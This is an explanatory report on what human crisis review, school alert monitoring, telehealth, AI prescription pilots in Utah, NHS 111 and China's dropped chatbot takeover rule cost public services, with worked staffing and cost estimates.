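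We can tell from the 3,500 cases how much work Facebook created for public services, but not whether it was worthwhile. Facebook didn't publish how many posts its software flagged, how many of those its reviewers dismissed, or how many of the people visited had been in danger. Ian Barnett and John Torous argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019 that the programme resembled medical research and needed similar oversight, and that outside experts could not judge its accuracy without more data. Even if Facebook published the outcomes, experts would need to know how many of these people would have got help anyway, because a friend who saw the same post might have rung the police.

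The few public cases do not settle the question either. The New York Times found four police reports that began with an alert from Facebook. In one, a woman told the officer that she was not thinking of killing herself, but he insisted that she go to hospital. He may have been right, but the emergency visit resulted from a decision by a reviewer who had never spoken to her.

Meta reports that in the first half of 2025, people in the EU appealed against 20,069 removals of Facebook posts under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and that it restored 5,375 posts after such appeals, or about 27%. This rate covers only removals that people appealed, but it suggests that even a company with years of practice often misjudges how people write about these subjects.

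### What schools pay, and how many alerts are wrong

American schools buy a service much closer to crisis review. Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon and Lightspeed Alert scan what pupils write or search for on school accounts and devices for signs of suicide, violence or abuse. All three offer human review, in which an employee or contractor reads the flagged material and contacts the school if it seems serious. Outside school hours, an urgent alert may go to the police.

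The price is low. The school district in Vancouver, Washington, paid about $328,000 for three school years of Gaggle. With roughly 22,000 pupils, that is about $5 per pupil per year, including human review. This is close to the $4 a year estimated earlier for each person enrolled in ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, assuming the less accurate software. GoGuardian and Lightspeed are harder to compare because they usually quote each district its own price.

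Gaggle can charge so little because reviewers spend very little time on each pupil. The 74, an education news site, reported in 2022 that some of Gaggle's first-line reviewers earned about $10 an hour. At that wage, the whole $5 annual fee would buy half an hour of review per pupil, but the fee must also cover software, sales and more senior staff.

Many alerts are still wrong after human review. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the school district to nearly 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 came from homework. District officials still defended the system because they believed it had helped them reach pupils in real danger. Parents may well accept roughly 800 false alarms in exchange for 400 useful warnings.

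School staff then follow up on the alerts. If they spend half an hour on each of the 800 non-issues and three hours on each of the other 400 alerts, that comes to 1,600 hours, or $64,000 at $40 an hour. At $5 per pupil, a district of about 10,000 pupils, such as Lawrence, would pay Gaggle only $50,000 a year. On these assumptions, the alerts cost more to follow up than to buy, not counting police or hospital costs. Three-quarters of the staff time would go to pupils who may need help, so better software would save the district less than the number of false alarms suggests.

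Some alerts lead to much more expensive care. In Polk County, Florida, school police described nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, of which 72, about one in seven, led to a pupil's involuntary hospitalisation under the state's mental health law. These alerts may have saved the lives of pupils in serious danger, but a mistake by the monitoring company would have put a child in a locked ward and possibly left the family with a bill.

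Police visits can also frighten the people they are meant to protect. The New York Times reported in 2024 that officers in Neosho, Missouri, came to a 17-year-old's home at night because GoGuardian's software had flagged a poem she wrote years earlier. District staff also credited the software with catching real emergencies. Researchers at RAND reviewed this kind of monitoring in 2023 and found little evidence on how accurate it is or whether it prevents suicides. Schools have therefore been buying it largely based on individual stories, and a district that stops using it risks being blamed if a student later dies by suicide.

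### Judging a post and judging a person

A content moderator applies written rules to a post and can see most of the information she needs on the screen, while a crisis reviewer has to guess what a person will do in the next few hours. The same sentence can be a line from a story, a memory or a plan, and reviewers of school alerts often can't tell which. More training would help, but reviewers can get some of the missing information only by asking the user.

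Mistakes in crisis review are also harder to correct than mistakes in moderation. Meta restores a post when it accepts an appeal, and its median time to decide appeals on Facebook and Instagram is 0.9 hours. A company can't take back a police visit or a message telling a mother that her son may be suicidal, and it can't make up for a missed emergency by reviewing the conversation the next day. Crisis review therefore needs better-qualified people who take more time over each case, with enough of them available at every hour. They would probably cost more than the $20 wage paid to moderators.

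Requiring companies to keep more reviewers on duty would shorten the wait but would not make the reviewers' judgements more accurate. China's proposal to have staff take over conversations would have required even more skill.

The risk to workers may also differ. Crisis reviewers mostly read text, which should spare them the images that harmed many moderators. But a crisis reviewer might believe that she let someone die, which is unlikely for a moderator who leaves a hateful post online. If the company never learns what happened to the user, the reviewer may not find out whether she was right. An employer could reduce the strain with shorter shifts, a second opinion on difficult cases and paid time to recover, but each would require hiring more people for the same number of conversations.

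Schools can check on pupils in person, an advantage that a chatbot company would find hard to buy. A counsellor who receives a doubtful alert can often find the pupil within hours, ask how she is and notice whether she seems different from last week. ChatGPT's reviewers may know little more than a user's email address and what the user has typed.

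## Telehealth: what clinicians cost, and what cheap first contact passes on to hospitals

Unlike a reviewer reading a flagged conversation, a clinician can ask the user how she is. Telehealth companies sell clinicians' time by video, phone and text, and their accounts show what the kind of human help that chatbots recommend costs. This help is expensive enough that health services keep looking for a cheaper first contact, using software or staff without clinical qualifications. England has tried this on a large scale, and some of the work shifted to the ambulance service and added to costs in one London district's health budget.

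### What a session with an online therapist costs

Talkspace, an American online therapy company, had revenue of $228.9 million in 2025, of which insurers paid $171.5 million. If that money paid for 1.6 million sessions, each session brought in about $107. This amount also has to cover billing, technology and marketing, so the therapist receives only part of it.

That is less than the $160 or so that Kansas spends per crisis-line contact, even though a therapist needs a professional licence and usually talks for longer. Much of the difference arises because therapists work by appointment, while crisis lines also pay staff to wait for calls, including overnight.

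The appointment system also makes telehealth a poor substitute for a crisis line. A therapist who holds 25 sessions a week and sees every client weekly has 25 clients. If one of them becomes suicidal on Saturday night, the next appointment may not be until Wednesday. The therapist can ask about the danger, work out a safety plan and call an ambulance if necessary during a session, but between sessions her clients may need the same emergency services as everyone else.

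Giving one $107 session a week to each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal planning would cost about $6.7 billion a year. It would take around 54,000 therapists, assuming each holds 25 sessions a week for 46 weeks a year. At that rate, these users would go through Talkspace's 1.6 million sessions in just over nine days.

Unlike most crisis lines, Talkspace bills insurers. Its revenue from them more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, while revenue from individuals paying for themselves halved to $17.5 million. A crisis line can't easily bill insurers because it promises free help to callers who may not give their names. But relying on insurers and other large customers is risky. Four customers supplied $108 million of Talkspace's revenue in 2025, nearly half the total, so losing one would put the company in difficulty.

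### Keeping a clinician in reserve

An AI service can be much cheaper if software handles ordinary cases and a clinician handles only the exceptions. Several companies are trying this in Utah. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a programme that suspends particular state rules for a company for 12 months while officials collect data on the results.

One participant, Legion, uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants. The AI can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew an antipsychotic. It must pass the patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. Legion will therefore need access to clinicians even if its software improves.

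The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* describes a mental health app for pupils in participating school districts. The app holds guided conversations, encourages healthy coping and is meant to recognise when a pupil needs a human. If that human is a school counsellor, the district already pays her salary, and she will have more work when the app finds distressed pupils.

The cost per user of keeping a clinician on duty depends heavily on how many users share the service. Round-the-clock cover by one clinician at a time costs about $700,000 a year, assuming $80 an hour including overheads. With 10,000 users, that is $70 each per year. If 0.15% of them needed a half-hour conversation in a given week, clinicians would spend less than 5% of their time on duty talking to users.

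A service with a million users would have 1,500 such conversations a week, enough to keep four or five clinicians busy on average. With seven on duty, the average wait would be about two and a half minutes, according to the queueing formula used for 988. The annual cost would be $4.9 million, or just under $5 per user. Adding users would lower the cost per user only slightly, because the clinicians would already be busy for most of their shifts. False alarms would raise the cost because each would take up clinician time.

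### Utah's AI prescriptions for acne

Another Utah pilot shows how a company can reduce human checking over time. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on 5 October that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the software chooses from treatments that Nolla has approved in advance. It doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe oral medication.

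Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician reviews only a sample. Reports differ on how often these later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company's blog post, describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10% sample each month in the third. According to the post, two physicians check each prescription for the first 100 patients.

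The next table shows the estimated savings from this tapering, assuming that each review takes five minutes, a physician costs $150 an hour and each patient gets one prescription.

| Stage | Review | Cost of review per prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians, before the patient gets it | $25.00 |
| Up to 500 patients | One physician, afterwards | $12.50 |
| Later patients | One physician, for 10% of prescriptions | $1.25 |

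The review costs the equivalent of five months of a patient's subscription in the first stage and about a week's worth in the last. For 100,000 patients, Nolla would spend $125,000 on checking a sample, compared with $2.5 million on having two physicians check everything. Reviewing after the prescription also removes the patient's wait for a doctor, which may matter more to her than the money.

Nolla's patients can also message a licensed physician at any time for no extra charge. Keeping a physician on duty around the clock at $150 an hour would cost about $109,000 a month, which is what about 22,000 patients pay in subscriptions. A pilot with a few hundred patients can't cover that from fees. But Nolla has promised only that patients can write at any time, so a doctor can answer a question about a rash the next morning.

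Nolla may have to pay if the treatment harms someone, because Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's output. This gives Nolla a financial reason to keep checking carefully even after the state allows it to check less. ThroughLine, by contrast, caps its liability to a user of its crisis-line directory at $100.

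In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic used AI to renew prescriptions for common medicines. The board objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. Nolla worked with the board before launching its own pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot still raises questions under federal law, which Utah cannot waive.

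### Why checking a sample suits acne better than suicide risk

Clinicians who treat acne quickly get plenty of evidence of their mistakes. If a cream irritates the skin or doesn't work, the patient can see it and a doctor can prescribe something else. If a tenth of treatments went wrong, 500 patients would make about 50 complaints.

Suicide is much rarer and irreversible. To enter each new stage, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians and have no serious adverse events. Suppose an AI handled mental health cases under the same rule, and one patient in 1,000 would die or be seriously injured during the trial even with good care. Among 500 patients, the chance of at least one such event would be 39%, so a good system would often fail. A bad system that doubled the risk would still have a 37% chance of passing. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each of two groups to have a good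 chance of telling these systems apart.

Agreement with physicians can be misleading for the same reason. A physician checks Legion's first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the AI must agree with the physician on more than 98% of them. A physician checks the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, Legion moves to monthly random samples. If five of the 1,000 patients in the second stage were suicidal and the AI missed all five but agreed with the physicians about everyone else, it would score 99.5% and pass.

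That makes the rule about passing suicidal patients to a human very important, and Utah does not relax it over time. Nolla has a similar rule for acne. A physician will review every case that involves an escalation or a side effect, even in the final stage. A chatbot company could likewise review every flagged conversation and only a sample of the others.

Randomly checking users the software didn't flag would be an expensive way to find the people it missed. In the earlier example of reviewing every ChatGPT user, the software missed 60,000 people at risk each week among about 790 million unflagged users, or one in 13,000. At ten minutes per conversation and $40 an hour, finding one of them by random checks would take roughly 2,200 hours and cost $88,000. The checks would still help estimate how many people the software misses, but they would come too late to help most of them.

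### NHS 111: cheaper first contact and more ambulances

England's National Health Service (NHS) has a 24-hour phone line, 111, for medical problems that are urgent but not emergencies. The call handlers are trained, but most have no clinical qualifications. They ask questions displayed by a computer program, which leads them to a recommendation, such as resting at home, seeing a doctor or waiting for an ambulance. Nurses are available to advise the call handlers.

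The NHS expected 111 to relieve the emergency services by directing people to the right place first time. *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner, O'Cathain, Knowles and colleagues, 2013) tested this by comparing four areas that had piloted 111 with three similar areas that had not, to separate the effect of 111 from changes happening everywhere. The seven areas had 3.6 million residents in total, and the study covered two years before the pilots started and one year after.

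In its first year, 111 handled 277,163 calls from a population of 1.8 million. Calls to NHS Direct, the older advice line that 111 was due to replace, fell by 19.3%. Calls to the ambulance service, visits to emergency departments and use of urgent care centres and similar services did not change overall. But ambulance incidents, broadly the cases that a crew responds to, rose by 2.9% (plausible range 1.0% to 4.8%).

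If the pilot areas normally had one ambulance incident a year for every ten residents, the 2.9% rise would mean about 5,200 extra incidents, or one for every 53 calls to 111. The number of people ringing for an ambulance had not changed, so the extra incidents probably came from calls to 111. A call handler can't see the patient, and a program designed to be cautious will treat a vague answer about chest pain as a possible heart attack. The 111 line saves money by employing fewer nurses, but the ambulance service pays for the extra journeys.

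Activity across the whole emergency and urgent care system also rose in every pilot area, by 4.7% to 12% a month. The increase remained when Turner and colleagues assumed that 111 would eventually take over all calls to NHS Direct and to family doctors' out-of-hours services. So 111 seems to have attracted people who would otherwise have waited or managed alone. Some of them may have needed help, and the study didn't measure whether their health improved. It also covered only one year and four areas, which is a narrow basis for judging a new service. BMJ's *NHS 111 increases ambulance and urgent and emergency care use* (2013) noted that the NHS began the national launch in the spring of 2013, months before the results appeared.

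Later research has not settled the matter. *Has the NHS 111 urgent care telephone service been a success* (2017) concluded that less qualified staff had taken over much of the work, but that nobody had established whether the service was cost-effective. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* cites some studies in which 111 seemed to increase demand and others in which it seemed to prevent many unnecessary emergency visits. *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First* found little definitive evidence that phone and online assessment keeps people out of emergency departments.

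Cheap first contact can also run short of staff. NHS 111 now receives 20.6 million calls a year, and nearly 18% of callers give up before speaking to an adviser, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026). That is about 3.7 million calls. Some of these people presumably recover, while others go to hospital without advice.

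Using doctors instead of call handlers doesn't guarantee savings. Some English practices adopted a "telephone first" system, in which every patient speaks to a doctor by phone before getting an appointment. *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* found that when practices switched, emergency department visits didn't change and emergency admissions rose 2%. Emergency admissions rose 4% for conditions that good primary care could in principle keep out of hospital. Results varied widely between practices, so how each practice ran the system may have mattered more than the system itself.

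The 2.9% figure doesn't apply directly to chatbots, because a 111 call handler can send an ambulance, while a chatbot can usually only suggest calling one, and many users will ignore the suggestion. The more useful finding is that a free service open at all hours brought in new demand instead of just moving existing demand to a cheaper service.

### GP at Hand: when one district pays for patients across London

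Babylon, a private company, ran an app called GP at Hand that offered NHS patients a video or phone consultation with a doctor, usually within two hours. To join, patients had to leave their old practice and register with one in Fulham, west London, though most never needed to go there.

The payment system had not been designed for patients who registered with a practice outside their own district. A clinical commissioning group (CCG), the local body that paid for hospital treatment and other care, was responsible for everyone registered with a practice in its district, so a 28-year-old in east London who signed up on her phone became a cost to Hammersmith and Fulham CCG. A spokesman told Digital Health News that more than 40,000 people had joined in under six months and that the CCG's budget would need to increase. If each of them needed £400 of care a year beyond what the practice provided,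 the CCG would have to pay an extra £16 million a year until its funding caught up.

Most of that money was not a new cost to the NHS, because the patients' home districts no longer had to pay for them. But the patients had come from so many places that the effect on any other CCG was minimal, according to HFMA's *Digital services*, an article from an association for NHS finance staff. That left one district with a strong reason to complain about its large bill, while dozens of others had savings too small to mention.

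NHS England and the CCG offered up to £250,000 for an independent evaluation, which the research company Ipsos MORI published in May 2019. *Private Video Consultation Services and the Future of Primary Care* (Salisbury, Quigley and colleagues, 2020), which shares a co-author with the evaluation, later described the results. Of the 1,452 patients who answered a survey, 71% thought the care was better than at their previous practice. Only 6% of those invited had replied, so the survey may overstate patients' satisfaction.

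Babylon's patients were unusually young and healthy. About 94% were under 45, and only 0.28% were over 70, compared with 12% at an average English practice. According to the evaluation, as reported by Pulse, a magazine for doctors, neighbouring practices could be left with more complex patients, whose costs Babylon did not have to bear. A company can offer quick and cheap first contact partly because the people who need the most time go elsewhere.

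GP at Hand may also have created new demand, since 47% of the patients surveyed said they used it more regularly than their old practice. Visits to emergency departments appeared to fall after people joined, but the evaluators thought other differences between the groups might explain this. Babylon could not give them data on patients' health outcomes or referrals to other NHS services. Digital Health News reported that the evaluators could not say whether the service was affordable.

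The NHS responded by changing how it paid. It revised Hammersmith and Fulham's funding for 2019/20 to reflect the longer patient list and decided to base an extra payment for London practices on where patients lived, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. In June 2019, NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Digital-First Primary Care* (2019) proposed recalculating CCG budgets every quarter so that money would follow patients sooner. Once a practice had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 patients from another district, it would automatically get a separate contract there, and that district would become responsible for them again. NHS England settled the final rules that September.

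Babylon ran out of money and put much of its British business into administration in August 2023. eMed bought GP at Hand and kept it running, according to NHS for Sale, which campaigns against privatisation. Local services had to plan for tens of thousands of patients around a company that failed within a few years.

The NHS could correct the payments because every patient had registered somewhere, so officials could see whose costs had moved and where. Nobody keeps such a register of chatbot users. When ChatGPT refers a user in Ohio to 988, neither the crisis line nor the hospital that later treats her is likely to record that the referral came from OpenAI.

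### What happens after the crisis line

Most people who contact a crisis line need only the conversation, but a few need someone to come to them. A mobile crisis team, typically of mental health workers, can visit a person at home and sometimes resolve the crisis there. Otherwise, police may make a welfare check, or the person may go to an emergency department and perhaps be admitted to hospital.

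Estimates of what a mobile crisis visit costs vary widely. Optum, a company that directs people to such teams, quotes SAMHSA figures of $360 for a visit and $10,233 for an emergency department visit followed by a hospital stay. *Mobile crisis response*, by WSIPP, a research institute set up by Washington State, puts the cost of a crisis team at $1,407 per person in 2022 dollars. This estimate divides the total hours nurses staffed a team by the number of people served, so it probably includes time spent waiting for the next case, which is greater for teams that respond faster. The Washington State Health Care Authority's *Mobile Crisis Response Payment Options* (2023) considered paying teams extra for arriving within a set time.

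The next table estimates the costs that would follow from 1,000 crisis-line contacts. The number of contacts that lead to each response is an assumption, as are the costs of a police check (two officers for an hour at $60 each) and an emergency department visit without admission.

| Response | Cost each | Number per 1,000 contacts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile crisis visit | $360 to $1,407 | 30 | $11,000 to $42,000 |
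| Police welfare check | $120 | 10 | $1,200 |
| Emergency department visit only | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| Emergency department visit and hospital stay | $10,233 | 5 | $51,000 |
| All responses | | 55 | $73,000 to $105,000 |

On these assumptions, each contact with a crisis line leads to another $73 to $105 of spending elsewhere. That is more than the $20 a contact might cost at a large, busy centre, but less than the $160 it costs in Kansas. The five hospital stays account for 49% to 70% of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on how often a call ends in admission. If chatbots sent 988 an extra 468,000 contacts a year, the figure calculated earlier for an uptake of 5%, the spending elsewhere would come to $34 million to $49 million.

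Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people on low incomes), federal grants and state funds pay for most mobile crisis teams and similar care, according to Brookings' *Paying the fair share*. Private insurers spend relatively little on it, even though many people who arrive at emergency departments in a mental health crisis have private insurance. In 2021 Congress authorised the federal government to pay 85% of Medicaid's spending on mobile crisis teams, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Improve Behavioral Health Crisis Systems* (2022). At that rate, a $360 visit costs the federal government $306 and the state $54.

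### When a conversation saves a hospital stay

Some of these callers would have gone to hospital anyway, and a counsellor may have kept others from going. The counsellors and the later services in the table would together cost between $93,000 and $265,000 per 1,000 contacts. At $10,233 per hospital stay, the line would cover that cost if it prevented between 9 and 26 stays, or at most about one for every 38 people who made contact.

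A mobile crisis team can pay for itself in a similar way if it prevents one hospital stay in every 28 visits at $360 a visit, or one in every seven at $1,407. Better Care Playbook's *Mobile crisis teams for adults with complex needs* describes a 2001 study in which people seen by a mobile team were less likely to enter hospital than those who went to a psychiatric emergency department. But the emergency department patients may have been more seriously ill to begin with. Comparing a $360 visit with a $10,233 hospital stay also exaggerates the saving, because many people whom a team visits would never have needed a bed.

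Crisis teams sometimes arrive too late to save the cost of an emergency visit. Minnesota's teams carried out 19,224 face-to-face assessments in 2023, of which 4,540, nearly a quarter, took place in emergency departments and 769 in jails (National Alliance on Mental Illness, 2025). The teams in emergency departments may still have prevented some admissions. About a third of the assessments took place in the client's home, where more of the cost could still be avoided.

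Savings also tend to go to someone other than the service that produced them. If a counsellor in Kansas calms a caller who has private insurance, her insurer avoids a $10,233 bill and the state pays $160. The insurer does not have to share the difference with the crisis line. A chatbot company that calmed the same person would get none of it either, so it has little financial reason to find out whether its product keeps people out of hospital.

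### How to measure a chatbot's effect on public services

Measuring the net effect of chatbots on public services would require comparing people who have one with similar people who don't. Neither Ajmani and colleagues nor Rein and colleagues made that comparison.

The NHS 111 study is a possible model for measuring this. A company could introduce a new crisis panel in some states several months before others, and researchers could compare calls to 988, ambulance journeys and emergency visits. But the effect would be tiny compared with hospitals' total workload. With 39,000 extra crisis-line contacts a month and the shares assumed in the table, emergency departments would see 585 more patients a month, or about one in 22,000 visits if the American total is 13 million a month. Researchers would have to look only at mental health cases, and even then they might miss the effect.

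A randomised trial among users would be more sensitive. The company could show one group a plain crisis-line number and another a panel with a call button and help deciding what to say. With users' permission, researchers could ask them a week later whom they had contacted and check their hospital records. The follow-up would have to include people who contacted nobody, since some will have felt better and others will have given up on finding help.

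## China's human-takeover rule: a staffing duty proposed and dropped

On 27 December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring chatbot companies to provide a person to take over the conversation from the AI if a user clearly talked of suicide or self-harm. The final rules, issued on 10 April 2026 and in force since 15 July, omit this duty, which would have required paid counsellors. Companies must still alert the user's guardian or emergency contact, a step that relies on unpaid relatives and friends.

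### The draft and the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), which invited comments until 25 January. Under Article 11, a company had to watch for extreme emotions and heavy dependence, and step in when it found them. If a user seemed to be at high risk, the chatbot had to send prepared messages that offered comfort, encouraged the user to seek help and explained how to reach professionals. A human had to take over only when a user clearly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm. The company then also had to contact a guardian or emergency contact promptly.

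*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full translation of the final measures by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Article 13 now requires a company in the same situation to intervene with "necessary measures", such as providing assistance, and to contact the guardian or emergency contact promptly. It doesn't require a human to do any of this. A company might try to comply by sending one automatic message to the user and another to her mother, though a regulator could decide that this was too little.

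| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users | Only services with continuing emotional interaction |
| When a user clearly talks of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over, and the company alerts a contact | The company takes "necessary measures" and alerts a contact |
| Who must give a contact at registration | Minors and older people | Users in general |
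| Staff | Suited to the product's scale, business and users | Suited to the service's type, scale and users |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to RMB 200,000 (about $30,000) |

Article 9 of the final measures requires companies to have staff for "content management". The draft already included this duty in almost the same words, so it is not a substitute for the takeover rule. Article 9 sets no staffing ratio, working hours or response time, and a company could plausibly comply by employing moderators who never speak to a user.

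The wider duty to collect contacts makes it more likely that someone will receive an alert. But unlike OpenAI's rules for Trusted Contact, Article 13 does not require the contact's consent or a human review before an alert goes out. Companies must also alert the same person when a user faces a major financial loss, not only in cases involving suicide.

### Why the regulator may have dropped it

Concordia AI, which belongs to a working group at one of China's main standards bodies, compared the draft and final rules in its newsletter article *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026). It described the final wording on intervention as softer and concluded that requirements industry would have struggled to implement at scale had been removed. The final version is stricter on protecting children and completely bans offering them virtual partners or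 relatives.

This interpretation is reasonable, but it comes from an observer, not from the regulator or a company. Among other commentators, Singer and Sheehan (2026) called takeover "logistically complicated" in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* expected companies to find the draft extremely hard to put into practice. None of them quoted a company's estimate of takeover's cost.

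The other changes support the idea that the regulator wanted to reduce the burden on companies. The draft barred companies from training AI on users' conversations without separate consent. Singer and Sheehan predicted in February that the regulator would soften or remove this rule, and the final measures apply it only to sensitive personal information. The regulator dropped the takeover duty along with other expensive duties, although it may also have doubted that takeover would help users.

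### What a takeover service would cost

A flagged conversation can wait an hour for a reviewer, but a user told that a person is about to join can't reasonably wait that long. The company therefore needs enough counsellors free at all hours to join within minutes. It also has to send one to every false alarm, at least long enough to find out that nothing is wrong.

The next table estimates the staff needed to keep the average wait below two minutes, using the queueing formula applied earlier to 988. It assumes that 0.15% of weekly users are at risk, that the software catches 95% of them, and that flags arrive at random, at the same average rate day and night. The calculation allows 30 minutes for a real takeover and five for a false alarm. Each place on the rota needs five employees, as at an American crisis line, and each employee is assumed to cost RMB 120,000 a year, including overheads.

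| Weekly users | Other users wrongly flagged | Takeovers a week | Counsellors on duty | Employees | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 240 | 2 | 10 | RMB 1.2 million |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,140 | 3 | 15 | RMB 1.8 million |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 24,200 | 52 | 260 | RMB 31 million |
| 10 million | 1% | 114,000 | 95 | 475 | RMB 57 million |

With the less accurate software, counsellors spend more than half of their conversation time on false alarms. More accurate software would save the larger service RMB 26 million a year.

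The small service pays RMB 12 to 18 per user a year, while the large one pays RMB 3 to 6. A hundred small apps with the better software would need 200 counsellors on duty in total if each ran its own service, but only 52 if they shared one. Sharing would save about RMB 90 million a year, but it would require users' consent, because both versions of the rules generally forbid companies from passing conversations to a third party without it.

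The rule's scope affects the cost even more than the software's accuracy does. Singer and Sheehan thought the draft's definition could cover nearly every public chatbot. Doubao, the AI assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). If all of them used it every week and the rule covered the whole app, ByteDance would need about 8,200 employees to handle takeovers even with the better software, which would cost nearly RMB 1 billion a year. The narrower final scope would have removed most of that cost even if the regulator had kept the takeover duty.

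On these assumptions, staffing one position around the clock would cost RMB 600,000 a year, three times the maximum fine. It would cost less than that fine only if each employee cost less than about RMB 3,300 a month. Fines of RMB 100,000 to 200,000 apply only when a violation endangers someone's life or health and harm follows. In other serious cases, the limit is RMB 100,000.

The comparison is partly hypothetical, because the final measures added fines only after dropping the draft's human-takeover duty. The main threat to companies is that officials can halt a service in serious cases, which both versions allow. A halt could ruin a company that sells only AI companions. A company with a popular general assistant can do without companions, and two of China's largest such companies gave theirs up on the day the rules took effect.

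### The companions that disappeared

*China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* (Maynard, 2026) reports that Tencent removed user-built characters from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba told users of Doubao and Qwen on 4 July that they would do the same on 15 July. The characters included virtual partners and imitations of dead relatives. The general assistants in all three apps kept working.

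The new rules clearly prompted the removals. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that the companies cited uncertainty about the rules, and the government had not yet published detailed standards for complying. It is much less certain that staffing costs played a part. The takeover duty had been dropped three months earlier, so the companies were not escaping a requirement to hire counsellors. They may have wanted to avoid the remaining duties to intervene and alert contacts, but they had other reasons too. Keeping virtual partners away from minors requires reliable age checks, and officials in Shanghai had removed more than 14,000 user-built companions in a campaign that Maynard describes. Some users suspect, without evidence, that the government wants women to have more children instead of AI boyfriends.

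ByteDance stayed in the companion business and directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters, where it still has to comply with the rules. Analysts told Lv that other companies might also move risky features out of their main apps. This could improve safety if the smaller app has better safeguards and trained staff. However, Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, still described age checks as something the app "may" require.

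The change was abrupt for users. *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. Song Wenxin, 22, told Fu that AI had supported her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age there. According to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*, Doubao's users could read their old conversations for three more months, but neither Doubao nor Qwen let users take a character elsewhere. The final measures require a company to announce that it is closing a service, but not to help users distressed by the closure.

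Just Security reports that some parents were relieved, and users may be better off without an AI partner that encourages dependence. But people who lose a companion may tell the general assistant about their despair instead. The measures exclude work, study and question-answering tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. If officials treat the assistant as such a tool, the company has no duty under Article 13 to intervene or alert anyone. Others may move to smaller apps, which kept running after the deadline and may have fewer staff.

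A takeover duty that applied only to companion services would strengthen this incentive. In the example above, a company that removed its companions could save RMB 31 million to 57 million a year, even if many of the same people kept writing to its assistant. A duty triggered by what a user writes, in any feature, would be harder to avoid, but it would bring back the large cost of covering a whole app.

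### What people with suicidal thoughts want from a chatbot

How much users lost when the regulator dropped takeover depends partly on whether they would have wanted it. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) studied this in the United States in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. They analysed Reddit posts about using AI for emotional support, then built a survey from what they found. All 202 respondents were adults who had had mental health problems in the past year and had used a chatbot for support. Of these, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in that year, and 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

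Respondents imagined someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking of killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. They ranked six possible replies from most to least appropriate. The favourite, acknowledging what the person had said and then showing standard crisis resources, ranked above showing the resources immediately. Respondents were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

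The researchers also scored how strongly each group preferred crisis resources or a human to replies that kept the conversation going, on a scale from −3 to +3 where positive numbers favoured resources or a human. The score averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had them, and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. On average, the people most likely to face a takeover therefore had almost no preference either way. The score also combines human contact with phone numbers and links, so it doesn't measure how the highest-risk group felt about takeover alone.

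The result also doesn't show whether people would support the Chinese draft, because the respondents were American and the situation was imaginary. Nor does a preference show which reply would keep someone safest, and someone in a crisis may want something different from what she chose when calm.

The most common reason respondents gave for using AI, chosen by 62.4%, was that they didn't want to burden or worry another person. About one in five (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, said that going into hospital would leave nobody to watch him.

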